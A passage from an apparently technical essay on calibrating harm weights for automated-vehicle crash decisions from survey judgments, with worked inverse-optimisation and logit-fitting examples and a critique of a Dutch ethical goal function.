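Sources disagree on whether people still want to save the larger group when they can choose equal treatment. Paulo and Kirchmair's book reports that 81.6 per cent did in Bigman and Gray's second study and that 17.9 per cent chose equality, but Hölzer believes the book reversed the two figures. His reading is hard to reconcile with Bigman and Gray's article. In their first study, saving more lives was the only preference that beat equality, and the article names lawfulness as the second study's only substantial departure from the first. Someone should recheck the data before using either figure to label a scenario.

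### How people distribute small risks

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl studied ordinary driving instead of a crash. They showed an automated car travelling between two other road users to a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. Each participant judged one traffic situation and could move the car left or right in 99 steps. The chance of a collision was very small and lowest in the middle. Moving closer to one road user made hitting that person more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

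With one person in each of the other cars, participants put the automated car almost exactly in the middle. When one car held more people, they moved the automated car away from it, even though this raised the total chance of a collision. The shift was modest, about two steps for each one-point increase in the ratio of passengers, and was about the same when participants imagined themselves inside the automated car. In a follow-up, 99 of 108 people correctly said the middle was safest for them, which confirmed that people understood the risk they were accepting.

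One comparison comes close to measuring a valence directly. Participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, though the difference was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.088). Every collision was fatal to everyone involved, so the cyclist's fragility could not explain any extra room, which would instead reflect priority for reasons other than harm.

Asking people to choose the vehicle's position suits benchmarks for ordinary driving better than asking them to choose between two victims. If the designer knows the collision probability at each position, the one people choose can serve as the desired outcome and show how much extra risk they accept to protect somebody else.

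### What 274 philosophers judged

Asking experts might seem to avoid the problem of badly worded surveys. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy to test the Agent-Deed-Consequence model. According to this model, people judge conduct by the person's character, whether the deed follows the rules, and how things turn out. In one story, a parent who is late taking a child to school reaches a yellow light. Versions differed in whether the parent was caring or abusive, whether the parent stopped or sped up, and whether the child arrived on time or missed school after a minor collision. In a second story, a man drives a cat to the vet. Each participant read one version of each story and rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10.

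Keeping the rules raised the average rating by 2.7 points, good character raised it by about 2.1, and a good outcome raised it by 1.1. Participants' preferred moral theories made no detectable difference. Most of this pattern came from the school story. In a separate analysis of the cat story, the model explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 49 per cent for the school story.

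These numbers cannot be used as valence weights. The 2.7 points are the difference between keeping a traffic rule and breaking it, and neither story involves having to hurt one person to protect another. The drivers are human, and participants knew how each journey ended, whereas a car has to choose based on risk. Agreement between utilitarians and their opponents about a yellow light is weak evidence that they would agree about the barrier.

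In AlphaGalileo's press release, *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, co-author Veljko Dubljević says of the agreement between schools of thought that "we can generalize the findings". The article is more cautious and recommends tests with lay people, other cultures and automated vehicles.

A follow-up by the same team, *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), supports the caution. The team gave slightly adapted versions of the two stories to 457 professional ethicists. Those who read them as text rated breaking the rule 1.37 points higher than keeping it, while those who watched video clips rated keeping it 1.66 points higher. Among 146 students watching immersive simulations, keeping the rules raised ratings by about 0.9 points. Cecchini and colleagues have no firm explanation for the reversal, but suggest that readers may have seen the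 violations as minor. *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019) had found virtual reality and text broadly comparable for trolley-like dilemmas, so the problem may be confined to everyday stories, but a benchmark about crossing double lines should still use more than one format.

Experts could help set a weight if researchers asked them instead in which versions of the barrier scenario the car should steer.

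### Outcomes that name no victim

People who dislike choosing a victim may prefer to write that the car should brake in its lane, treat the options as tied or draw lots. They may also want to leave the scenario out. These choices affect the pedestrian weight very differently.

| Entry for the barrier scenario | Effect on the pedestrian weight |
|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Must be below 2.25 |
| The options are exactly tied | Must be exactly 2.25 |
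| Either action is acceptable | None |
| Draw lots | Weights alone cannot produce this |
| Scenario left out | None, but weights from other scenarios still decide |

Calling the options tied restricts the pedestrian weight more than any other entry in the table, because it allows only one value. A second tie can require a different value, which makes the task impossible. With one passenger instead of two, for example, the totals are equal only at a weight of 1.125, so no pedestrian weight makes both versions ties. Most people who call a case a tie probably mean that they could accept either action, and the form should let them say so.

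The weighted sum allows a random choice only when the totals are equal, so a lottery requires a separate instruction. Designers could program the car to draw lots in certain situations, but those situations would provide no information about the weights.

The car may still meet a scenario on the road that designers left out. If the other scenarios produce a pedestrian weight of 3, the car will steer into the barrier, although nobody approved that outcome. Designers should therefore keep omitted scenarios on file and check how the car behaves in them with the finished weights.

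Staying on course can also be worse than choosing to swerve. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car about to kill a mother and her child. Swerving left would kill only the child, and swerving right would kill only the mother. A car that follows a rule of inaction would kill both. The researchers suggest first limiting the options to those that save the most lives, then choosing among these at random.

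### Braking as the default

Hölzer argues that braking, rather than evasive action, should be the default response in a crash. A car may legitimately swerve only if its software can reliably estimate the additional danger, and he doubts that current systems can. Other road users, including some the sensors have missed, may react unpredictably. If the car leaves the road, it may run onto loose ground, roll over or hit obstacles. Braking avoids adding these risks and fits the common preference for interfering as little as possible.

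Surveys that assume the brakes have failed cannot test this proposal, because they remove the option he recommends. The published Moral Machine example and the dilemmas Paulo and colleagues used both have this limitation.

His point about uncertainty is strong, but designers could include the extra danger in the harm figures instead. Suppose steering towards the barrier creates an expected harm of 2 to a second pedestrian whom the sensors missed. The switching point rises from 2.25 to 18 ÷ (9 − 1 − 2) = 3, so steering needs a stronger justification. The default is more attractive when nobody can estimate the extra harm even roughly.

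Hölzer adds that trolley-like situations would mostly result from someone breaking the law, and that it is questionable to weigh law-abiding people's lives against those of the people who caused the danger. This argument supports staying in lane when the pedestrian steps out carelessly, but not when she is crossing on a green light. In that case, the default of staying in lane has to be justified by uncertainty and non-interference.

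Making braking in lane the desired outcome in every scenario would leave the benchmark with almost nothing to calibrate. With one passenger in the car, braking in lane already requires a pedestrian weight below 1.125. If a softer barrier would cause that passenger a harm of 5 instead of 10, the switching point falls to 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.56. Braking in lane then requires a weight below 0.56, but the EU rules require at least 1, so no weight satisfies both.

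The default should therefore be one of the restrictions that rule out actions before the vehicle applies the weights. Exceptions for swerves that make nobody worse off would not need weights either, because any positive weights would favour such a swerve. Weights would still matter in ordinary driving and in deciding how hard to brake.

### Recording disagreement

Vote shares contain more information than majority labels, which are the same whether 51 or 95 per cent of people chose the outcome. Over several scenarios, vote shares can show how opinions about the weight are spread. Suppose 70 per cent of respondents want the car to steer when it has one passenger, 40 per cent when it has two and 15 per cent when it has three. If each person's answers follow a weighted sum, then 70 per cent of respondents support a pedestrian weight above 1.125, 40 per cent a weight above 2.25 and 15 per cent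 a weight above 3.375. The majority labels show only that the weight should lie between 1.125 and 2.25, and not that 30 per cent of respondents want a lower weight and 40 per cent a higher one.

Another option is to ask people which actions they could accept. If 85 per cent can accept staying in lane and 75 per cent can accept steering, the scenario probably shouldn't limit the weight, even if most people slightly prefer one action. A set of weights would fail only if it selected an action that a large share of people reject. Someone has to choose that share in advance, because a stricter cut-off leaves fewer weights in the range.

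If groups disagree consistently, each can have its own benchmark, and designers can check whether any weights satisfy all of them. Countries are an obvious place to start because their traffic laws also differ. Awad and colleagues found that people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally. The benchmark entry for the careless pedestrian in the barrier scenario might therefore need to vary by country, even where people agree about pedestrians in general.

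Majority labels can also contradict one another even when each person's judgments are consistent. Suppose three people judge three scenarios, with the car's own passengers weighted at 1. In the first, sparing a pedestrian a harm of 10 causes the passengers a total harm of 20. In the second, sparing the driver of another car a harm of 10 also causes the passengers a total harm of 20. In the third, sparing the pedestrian and the driver a harm of 10 each causes the passengers a total harm of 40.

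| | Pedestrian weight | Other driver's weight | Spare the pedestrian? | Spare the driver? | Spare both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2.5 | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | 1 | 2.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | | | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two majority answers require each weight to be above 2, while the third requires their sum to be below 4. No weights can meet all three requirements, even though each person's answers fit their own weights perfectly. Someone who kept only the majority row might conclude that the public was confused or that the weighted sum was the wrong rule. Designers should therefore keep all of each person's answers, so that they can fit weights to each person before combining the weights.

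## Calculating the weights from the desired outcomes

A desired outcome limits the weights because the chosen action must have a lower weighted total than every other action in the scenario. A scenario with three actions therefore gives two inequalities, and one with five gives four. For each rejected action:

*w*₁*h*₁(chosen) + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ(chosen) < *w*₁*h*₁(rejected) + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ(rejected)

The harms are known by this stage, so only the weights are unknown. With one unknown weight, each inequality rules out all values on one side of a switching point. With two, it rules out all pairs of values on one side of a straight line. The feasible range is the set of weights that satisfy all the inequalities.

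Finding weights that make a given action the best one is called inverse optimisation, because ordinary optimisation starts with the weights and finds the best action. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) reviews two versions. The first requires the weights to make every given decision exactly optimal. It suits design problems, where somebody wants to bring about particular decisions, so a panel that has agreed on its desired outcomes needs this version. The second allows errors and measures their size. It suits data on how people actually behave, and is usually the right version for raw survey answers.

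The calculation has to exclude the trivial solution in which every weight is 0, because every action then has a total of 0 and they all tie for best. *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023) rules out this solution by fixing the overall size of the weights. Fixing the passengers' weight at 1, as before, also rules it out and makes the results easier to interpret.

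UTA is a related method from research on helping people choose between options that differ in several respects. According to the MCDA Summer School (2018), Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos proposed it in 1982 to infer value functions from a ranking of a few example options. People often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to say how much weight safety should get against cost. Calibration relies on people also finding it easier to choose between crash outcomes than to assign weights to road users.

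### The pedestrian, the other car and the wall

The street scene in the 2020 article by Evans and colleagues is small enough for the weights to be calibrated by hand. The article gives the harm in each crash for initial speeds of 15 and 7.5 metres per second.

The expected harms need a correction first. A car that heads for the pedestrian can drift to either side, but one that heads for the other car or the wall can drift only one way, so in the article these two outer actions have a probability of success of 0.9 instead of 0.8. The article's tables use 0.9 for the people outside the car but 0.8 for its passengers. At the higher speed, for example, the passengers' expected harm from heading for the wall is printed as 12.64, but it should be 0.9 × 15.80 = 14.22. The table below uses 0.9 for everyone in both outer actions.

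| Initial speed | Car heads for | Harm if that crash happens | Expected harm, own passengers | Expected harm, other car | Expected harm, pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Other car | 8.77 own, 16.80 other car | 7.89 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| 15 m/s | Pedestrian | 15.71 pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| 15 m/s | Wall | 15.80 own | 14.22 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 7.5 m/s | Other car | 5.10 own, 10.85 other car | 4.59 | 9.77 | 0.56 |
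| 7.5 m/s | Pedestrian | 5.63 pedestrian | 1.12 | 1.09 | 4.50 |
| 7.5 m/s | Wall | 6.07 own | 5.46 | 0 | 0.56 |

As in the article, each vehicle counts as one road user. Let *p* be the pedestrian's weight and *v* the weight for the people in the other car, with the automated car's own passengers at 1. The weighted totals are then:

| Car heads for | Total at 15 m/s | Total at 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
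| Other car | 7.89 + 15.12*v* + 1.57*p* | 4.59 + 9.77*v* + 0.56*p* |
| Pedestrian | 2.46 + 1.68*v* + 12.57*p* | 1.12 + 1.09*v* + 4.50*p* |
| Wall | 14.22 + 1.57*p* | 5.46 + 0.56*p* |

Suppose that people in both cars have a weight of 1 and the pedestrian has a weight of *p*. Heading for the other car is then always worse than heading for the wall, because the pedestrian's part of the total is the same and the rest is 23.01 against 14.22 at 15 metres per second and 14.36 against 5.46 at 7.5 metres per second. The remaining choice is between heading for the pedestrian and heading for the wall. At 15 metres per second, their totals are 4.14 + 12.57*p* and 14.22 + 1.57*p*, which are equal when *p* is about 0.92. At 7.5 metres per second, they are 2.20 + 4.50*p* and 5.46 + 0.56*p*, which are equal when *p* is about 0.83.

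Those two switching points settle every possible pair of desired outcomes.

| Desired at 15 m/s | Desired at 7.5 m/s | Feasible range for the pedestrian's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Below 0.83 |
| Pedestrian | Wall | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Wall | Pedestrian | None |
| Wall | Wall | Above 0.92, with no upper limit |

### A narrow range

The second row contains the choices of risk-averse altruism, the profile that protects others only while its own passengers are safe from severe harm. A weight of 0.87, in the middle of the range, reproduces both choices. However, the chosen action's total is only about 3 per cent below the next best at either speed, and nobody can estimate crash harm that accurately. With the article's printed figures, before the correction from 0.8 to 0.9, the range would be 0.67 to 0.77, which doesn't overlap with the corrected range.

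The range is also on the wrong side of 1. A profile named after altruism turns out to need a pedestrian who counts for slightly less than a passenger, which the EU's approval rules don't allow. Giving the people in the other car a different weight doesn't help. Under the article's ranking, which puts the car's own passengers last, both *p* and *v* would have to be above 1. But hitting the pedestrian at the higher speed beats hitting the wall only if

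11.00*p* + 1.68*v* < 11.76

The left side is already 12.68 when both weights are 1, and raising either weight makes it larger, so no weights in the article's order produce these choices.

This result depends on counting each vehicle as one road user. The article puts three people in the automated car and two in the other. If every occupant suffers the harm listed for the vehicle and counts separately, the passengers' total harm triples and the other car's doubles. With each occupant's weight set to 1, the feasible range for the pedestrian's weight becomes 2.76 to 2.90. Weights of 2.7 for the pedestrian and 1.2 for each person in the other car also reproduce both choices, and they follow the article's ranking. The low weights therefore came from treating three passengers as one. A pedestrian weight can't be interpreted without knowing how the harm model counts people, so the two need to be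 reported together.

The range stays narrow either way because of how a weighted sum works. If halving the speed reduced every harm by the same proportion, every total would fall by that proportion too, and the same action would be chosen at both speeds. The choice can switch from the pedestrian to the wall only because some harms fall more than others. Heading for the pedestrian carries a small risk of drifting into the other car, which keeps its own speed, so that collision remains fairly dangerous when the automated car slows down. This makes the wall relatively more attractive at the lower speed.

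Without the drift, each action is certain to cause the intended crash, and the result reverses. The pedestrian's switching point becomes 15.80 ÷ 15.71, or 1.01, at the higher speed and 6.07 ÷ 5.63, or 1.08, at the lower. No weight then gives the choices of risk-averse altruism, while weights between 1.01 and 1.08 give the opposite pair. A range this narrow mostly reflects details of the crash model, so it is weak evidence about how much a pedestrian should count. The person calibrating should look for scenarios that give a wider range before trusting it.

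### An empty range

Threshold egoism protects the passengers until someone ranked above them faces severe harm. It steers the car towards the wall at 15 metres per second and towards the pedestrian at 7.5 metres per second. If the people in both cars have a weight of 1, choosing the wall at the higher speed requires a pedestrian weight above 0.92, while choosing the pedestrian at the lower speed requires a weight below 0.83, so no single pedestrian weight produces both choices.

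Changing the other car's weight doesn't produce the desired outcomes either. Preferring the wall to the other car at the higher speed requires *v* to be above 0.42. Preferring the wall to the pedestrian at the higher speed, but the pedestrian to the wall at the lower speed, requires *v* to be below 0.27. No pair of weights satisfies both conditions. Counting occupants separately makes no difference, since it only rescales the weights.

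The profile's answer at each speed is clear and deliberate, so the empty range here is not a sign of a mistaken judgment, as it can be in other cases. The answer switches because one crash exceeds a severity limit and the other doesn't, and a weighted sum has no such limit. Anyone who wants this behaviour would do better to program the limit directly than to look for weights that imitate it.

There is also a compromise. Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2005), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, list four moves for when UTA finds no value function that fits the examples:

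- accept the best imperfect fit
- make the value function more flexible
- revise the examples
- look among all the functions that fit nearly as well for one whose ranking is close enough to the original

UTA builds a function from several straight pieces, so an extra unit can count for more at one level than at another.

Suppose that in this scene the pedestrian's weight is 0.7 and any part of her harm above 7 counts double. This cutoff is close to the article's severity threshold for pedestrians, 6.94 metres per second. At the higher speed, her harm of 15.71 becomes 7 + 2 × 8.71 = 24.42, and the totals are 17.81 for hitting the pedestrian and 15.93 for hitting the wall. At the lower speed, her harm of 5.63 is unchanged, and the totals are 5.36 and 5.86. The car therefore heads for the wall at the higher speed and for the pedestrian at the lower speed, as it does under threshold egoism.

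Counting harm extra above a certain level requires two more numbers, that level and the size of the extra amount, and two scenarios can't determine them with any precision. The weight of 0.7 still violates the EU clause. But counting harm this way also helps with the problem, noted earlier, that many bruises can add up to one serious injury under a constant weight.

### A range with no upper limit

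Most people who want to protect pedestrians would probably choose the wall at both speeds. This sets a lower limit of 0.92 on the weight but no upper limit. Weights of 1 and 50 are both allowed, though with a weight of 50 the car would cause its passengers a harm of 49 to avoid causing a pedestrian a harm of 1.

The outcomes also provide no evidence that pedestrians should have priority. Equal weights send the car into the wall both times too, although someone who chooses those outcomes may feel that she has put the pedestrian first. At 15 metres per second, with every weight at 1, the total is 15.79 for hitting the wall and 16.71 for hitting the pedestrian.

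More scenarios in which the car spares the pedestrian can only raise the lower limit. An upper limit has to come from a scenario in which the people setting the weights think that sparing her would harm the passengers too much.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that is already braking hard. If the car stays in its lane, it will hit her at 2 metres per second. If it swerves, it will hit a parked lorry at 8 metres per second, before the brakes have had much effect. For simplicity, assume that each crash is certain and every vulnerability constant is 1. If *p* is the pedestrian's weight, the totals are 2*p* for staying in lane and 8 for swerving. If we want the car to stay in its lane, *p* must be below 4.

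The feasible range is now 0.92 to 4, or 1 to 4 where the EU rules apply. The range correctly excludes a weight of 50.

Asking people to rank all three actions can also provide an upper limit without a new scenario. UTA uses rankings because each comparison adds an inequality. Suppose that, at 15 metres per second, somebody ranks the wall first, the pedestrian second and the other car last. The first comparison requires the pedestrian weight *p* to be above 0.92. The second requires 4.14 + 12.57*p* to be below 23.01 + 1.57*p*, so *p* must be below about 1.72. If she ranks the other car second and the pedestrian last, *p* must be above 1.72 instead. Her first choice alone would not distinguish between these two rankings.

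### Picking a weight inside the range

Any weight between 0.92 and 4 gives all three desired outcomes, but the vehicle needs a single number. Several reasonable methods of choosing one give different values.

| Method | Pedestrian's weight |
|---|---|
| Midpoint of the range | 2.46 |
| Largest margin | 1.68 |
| Closest to equal weights | 1 |

The result of using the midpoint depends on which weight is fixed at 1. If the pedestrian's weight is fixed at 1 instead of the passengers', the passengers' weight ranges from 0.25 to 1.09, with a midpoint of 0.67. The same judgments then make the pedestrian count 1.49 times as much as a passenger, rather than 2.46 times.

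Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring angles. The two weights form an arrow on a graph, with the weight for people in cars on the horizontal axis and the pedestrian's weight on the vertical axis. Doubling both weights makes the arrow longer without changing its direction, so only the direction matters. A ratio of 0.92 is an angle of 42.5 degrees and a ratio of 4 is an angle of 76.0 degrees. The arrow farthest from both limits lies halfway between them, at 59.2 degrees, where the ratio is 1.68.

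With more classes, nobody can draw the graph, but the calculation is much the same. A computer looks for the weights, of fixed overall size, that give the largest *r* for which every rejected action satisfies

rejected total − chosen total ≥ *r* × size of the difference between their harms

The size of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared differences for each class. Dividing by it prevents a scenario from dominating just because its harms are large. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues call the resulting weights the incenter and show that they tolerate the largest shift in the data before one of the given decisions fails. They also show that whenever some weights fit the decisions with a margin, finding the incenter is a convex problem, which computers solve reliably. The main alternative, which minimises the largest angle to any other feasible set of weights, is generally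 too hard to compute.

Hajieghrary and colleagues do something similar for a car that follows a strict order of rules. They use a linear program to find weights well inside the region that reproduces the order. They prove that with squared penalties, no weights reproduce the order when a rule actually constrains the car, however large the weights are. The form of the penalty can therefore rule out every set of weights before anyone makes a moral judgment.

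A margin calculation can make weak evidence look solid. Without the lorry scenario, the two wall outcomes allow a pedestrian weight of 50 or even 5,000, yet the incenter is an ordinary 2.27. Its upper boundary is a weight of zero for people in cars, which nobody proposed. Designers should always check the range of allowed weights before they look at the incenter.

Picking the feasible weight closest to a starting value is a standard objective in the work that Chan and colleagues review. If the starting value is 1, people count equally except where the judgments require otherwise. This seems the easiest choice to defend to passengers, because each departure from equality can be traced to the outcome that required it. However, the weight tends to fall at the edge of the feasible range, where a small change in the harm figures can reverse a desired outcome. In this example the weight is 1, which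 gives the desired outcome in the wall scenario at 15 metres per second by a margin of only about 6 per cent.

It may be better to put off picking a number. Greco and colleagues keep every value function that fits the examples and report which preferences hold under all of them and which hold under at least one. For the pedestrian's weight, this means checking whether a new scenario's switching point falls inside the range of weights that fit the desired outcomes, which is 0.92 to 4. In the earlier simulation with two pedestrians and an oncoming car, the weighted sum switches at 2.39. The desired outcomes therefore don't settle that case, because the car hits a pedestrian with weights below 2.39 and the other car with weights above it. If the people setting the weights then say that the car should spare the pedestrian, the range shrinks to between 2.39 and 4. Greco and colleagues intend their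 method to be used in this back-and-forth way, which lets people concentrate on the cases that their earlier answers leave open.

### When the outcomes conflict

A conflict between two desired outcomes is easy to see. When there are thirty, a computer may report only that no weights produce them all, but the people who set the outcomes also need to know which outcomes conflict.

The three majority judgments discussed earlier, outcomes 1 to 3 in the table below, are a good starting point. We assume the pedestrian in the first scenario was on a marked crossing, and we add a fourth scenario in which she steps out carelessly. The other driver's weight is *d*.

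| Outcome | Scenario | Car should protect the person outside? | Requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sparing a pedestrian on a crossing 10 costs the passengers 20 | Yes | *p* > 2 |
| 2 | Sparing another driver 10 costs the passengers 20 | Yes | *d* > 2 |
| 3 | Sparing both 10 each costs the passengers 40 | No | *p* + *d* < 4 |
| 4 | Sparing a careless pedestrian 10 costs the passengers 15 | No | *p* < 1.5 |

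The desired outcomes conflict in two ways. Outcomes 1, 2 and 3 can't all hold, though any two of them can, and outcomes 1 and 4 contradict each other. Dropping outcome 1 resolves both conflicts, and a pedestrian weight of 1 and a driver weight of 2.5 then satisfy the remaining outcomes. Keeping outcome 1 would mean dropping outcome 4 and either outcome 2 or outcome 3.

Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues (2002) automate this search in *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model*. Their program gives each judgment a switch that is either 0 or 1. Setting a switch to 1 adds a huge number to one side of that judgment's inequality, so the inequality holds whatever the weights are. The program then finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities with as few switches at 1 as possible. To find the next smallest repair, it excludes that combination of switches and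 runs again. In their example, an eighth condition contradicts seven earlier ones. The possible repairs are dropping the eighth alone, the first and second, the second and third, or the third to sixth.

They list several repairs instead of just the smallest because people may prefer to give up two unimportant judgments rather than one important one. Mousseau, Dias and Figueira (2004), in *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models*, also attach confidence levels to judgments. Vote shares could serve as confidence levels. Suppose 90 per cent of voters backed outcome 1, 55 per cent backed outcome 2 and 52 per cent backed outcome 4. Dropping outcome 1 is the smallest repair, but it overrules a majority that is 40 points above half. Dropping outcomes 2 and 4 overrules majorities that are only 5 and 2 points above half, which seems much easier to accept.

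In this case, though, dropping an outcome straight away would be a mistake. Outcomes 1 and 4 conflict over right of way, and using separate weights for lawful and careless pedestrians resolves that without overruling anyone. Outcomes 1, 2 and 3 still conflict, and the remedy is to go back to the individual answers.

Another approach keeps every desired outcome but lets the weights miss each one by some amount. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues add an allowance to each inequality and minimise the average allowance, along with a penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large. UTA similarly adds up the errors in the value of each example. The result depends heavily on the units. For threshold egoism, with each car occupant's weight set to 1, minimising the total miss in harm units gives the pedestrian a weight of 0.92. The higher-speed choice is then at the boundary of the desired outcome,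 and the lower-speed choice misses by 0.35 units of harm. Lowering the weight to 0.83 would correct the lower-speed choice but make the higher-speed choice miss by 0.98.

The higher speed wins mainly because its harms are larger. As percentages of the best action's total, the two misses are nearly equal, at 5.9 and 6.8 per cent. Chan and colleagues describe both kinds of measure. A percentage is usually fairer when the benchmark set includes both bruises and fatal crashes, unless the people setting the weights want the worst crashes to have the most influence.

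### Fitting vote shares

The methods so far treat an outcome as something the car must do. When the data are votes, a logit model can also use the size of each majority. The model assumes that people usually prefer the action with the lower weighted total, and that they do so more reliably when the gap is large:

share choosing an action = exp(−*s* × its total) ÷ the sum of exp(−*s* × total) over all actions

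The number *s* measures how consistently people choose the action with the lowest total. If *s* is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, nearly everyone picks that action.

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) uses the same formula to learn a planner's weights from people driving small vehicles.

The planner proposes a limited set of motions, and the fitting uses the one closest to what the driver did as the driver's choice. The same approach would work for a benchmark scenario whose desired outcome doesn't exactly match any of the proposed motions.

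That model has no separate *s*, so larger fitted weights overall mean a more predictable driver, and only the ratios between weights show priority. Readers cannot tell whether a fitted pedestrian weight of 0.27 is high or low without dividing it by the passengers' weight.

The vote shares from the earlier barrier scenario show how the fitting works. In that invented poll, 70 per cent wanted the car to steer into the barrier with one passenger on board, 40 per cent with two and 15 per cent with three. Passengers count separately in this scenario. With *n* passengers, the total is 9*p* for staying in lane and 9*n* + *p* for steering. Only the gap between the totals matters, which is why analysts usually set the value of one option to zero, as *The logit choice model* (2019) explains. For two actions the formula reduces to

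ln(share steering ÷ share staying) = *s* × (8*p* − 9*n*)

The left side is 0.85 with one passenger, −0.41 with two and −1.73 with three. These values fall almost exactly on a straight line that drops by 1.29 for each extra passenger. The drop must equal 9*s*, so *s* is about 0.143. Extending the line back to zero passengers gives 2.15, which must equal 8*ps*, so *p* is about 1.87. With these two numbers the model predicts shares of 70, 39 and 15 per cent.

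The majority answers alone put the weight between 1.125 and 2.25, and the shares narrow it to a single value. The shares also show when a single weight fits the votes poorly. If the three values had been far from any straight line, no choice of *p* and *s* would have matched the votes, and the designers would have had to reconsider the harm figures or the rule.

A good fit doesn't explain why people disagree. Everyone may have a weight near 1.87 and answer a little erratically, or each person may be consistent but have a different weight. Both explanations produce the same shares. Taken literally, the second implies that about 10 per cent of people give the pedestrian a negative weight, meaning they would prefer her to be hurt. A model of differing weights should therefore allow only positive ones. Telling the explanations apart requires each person's answers to several scenarios, which is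 another reason to keep the individual answers.

Shares can also mislead when something that affects the votes is missing from the model. *Discrete-Choice Models of Demand*, a set of lecture notes on estimating demand from market shares, describes this problem for prices. If expensive products have attractive features that the analyst hasn't recorded, the estimated effect of price will be wrong. Similarly, if the pedestrian in a poll happened to look more careless in the pictures with more passengers, the fit would attribute the whole drop in support for steering to the passengers.

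Near-unanimous votes make *s* and the pedestrian weight hard to estimate. If everyone steers for one passenger and nobody does for two, the fit keeps improving as *s* grows, and in the limit any pedestrian weight between 1.125 and 2.25 fits equally well. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* includes a small penalty on large weights, which stops this growth but also partly determines where in the range the pedestrian weight falls. With votes that clear, it is more honest to go back to the inequalities and report the whole range.

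## What weights fitted to human choices look like

Several research teams have fitted weights to people's choices in traffic dilemmas, though none set out to calibrate valence weights. Gros, Kester and colleagues (December 2025) produced the fit closest to something a vehicle could run, in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*. They asked people on a Dutch university campus to choose between pairs of actions, then turned the answers into a formula that scores any action on six attributes. They call this formula an ethical goal function.

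### The Dutch ethical goal function

The team recruited 89 people, mostly students under 25, and dropped two after checks on attention. Each participant saw 24 scenarios drawn at random from a set of 30. A scenario described two actions in words, and the participant chose one of them or a third option in which the vehicle did nothing. Each description gave one of four levels for every attribute:

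- physical harm, from none to death
- psychological damage, from no distress to severe trauma
- the victim's moral responsibility, from running into the road without looking to being pushed
- "fair innings", or how much of a full life the victim has had, from over 80 years to a child's few
- legality of the vehicle's action, from fully legal to running a red light
- environmental harm, from minimal to large-scale destruction

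Most of the attributes came from an earlier study of 100 people, *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025). Participants rated physical harm, legality and two other attributes differently in critical scenarios, where serious harm was likely, than in ordinary driving. The goal function therefore has one set of weights for critical cases and another for non-critical ones.

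The function selects between two actions in two stages. The first stage sorts each action by physical harm into a low group (no injury or a minor one) or a high group (severe injury or death). If the two actions fall in different groups, the function selects the one in the low group, regardless of the other attributes. If both fall in the same group, the second stage adds up the coefficients for all six attributes and selects the action with the higher total. The coefficients come from a logit model fitted to 837 critical and 1,251 non-critical choices.

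The first-stage rule is sensible, but the main experiment didn't test it. Physical harm had dominated people's decisions in a pilot study, so Gros and colleagues never offered a low-harm action and a high-harm one in the same scenario. They expected the other attributes to stop mattering if they did.

None of the six attributes records whether the victim is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a passenger in the automated car. A pedestrian and a passenger of the same age, equally blameless and equally hurt, get the same score, so the results don't provide a pedestrian weight. The coefficients are also added to a score, whereas valence weights multiply harm, so a victim's innocence subtracts the same amount in the goal function whether she dies or survives with a severe injury.

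### Killing the careless to spare the blameless

These are the published coefficients for critical scenarios. A higher total is better.

| Attribute | Coefficient for each level |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Severe injury +0.45; death −0.70 |
| Psychological damage | Moderate distress −0.99; severe trauma −1.54 |
| Victim's responsibility | Full 0; partial −1.40; none −1.89; pushed −1.47 |
| Victim's age | Over 80: 0; 50–70: −0.33; 20–49: −1.77; child: −1.30 |
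| Legality of the action | Legal 0; minor infraction −1.71; moderate −1.24; severe −1.87 |
| Environmental harm | Minimal 0; low +0.49; moderate −0.41; high −0.60 |

Every action in a critical scenario caused either a severe injury or a death, so only the difference between their weights, 1.15, affects the choice. The positive weight on severe injury therefore does not mean that participants liked that outcome.

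That gap is smaller than the gap for blame. Suppose one action would kill a person who ran into the road without looking, and the other would severely injure a person on a crosswalk. If everything else is equal, the totals are

killing the responsible person: −0.70 + 0 = −0.70

severely injuring the blameless person: 0.45 − 1.89 = −1.44

The function selects the action that kills the careless person. The logit formula predicts that about 68 per cent of people choosing between these two actions would make the same choice.

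The coefficients for legality produce a ranking that is even harder to accept. The function ranks killing someone while obeying every rule above severely injuring the same person while committing a minor infraction, such as briefly crossing into a bus lane. The death scores −0.70, and the injury scores 0.45 − 1.71 = −1.26. Yet all the participants said a vehicle should always take physical harm into account, and 21 per cent said it should never consider legality.

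The design allows this because death and severe injury share a harm group. The first stage therefore treats them as equal, and in the second stage the difference between them is only one of six considerations. If death had its own group, the first stage would save the life in both examples. The design would then also need a rule for probabilities, because otherwise a tiny risk of death would outrank a near-certain severe injury.

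Many participants questioned in their comments whether people who are more to blame should suffer worse injuries. This suggests that participants did not really want the careless person to die, although they may have.

### How firm the coefficients are

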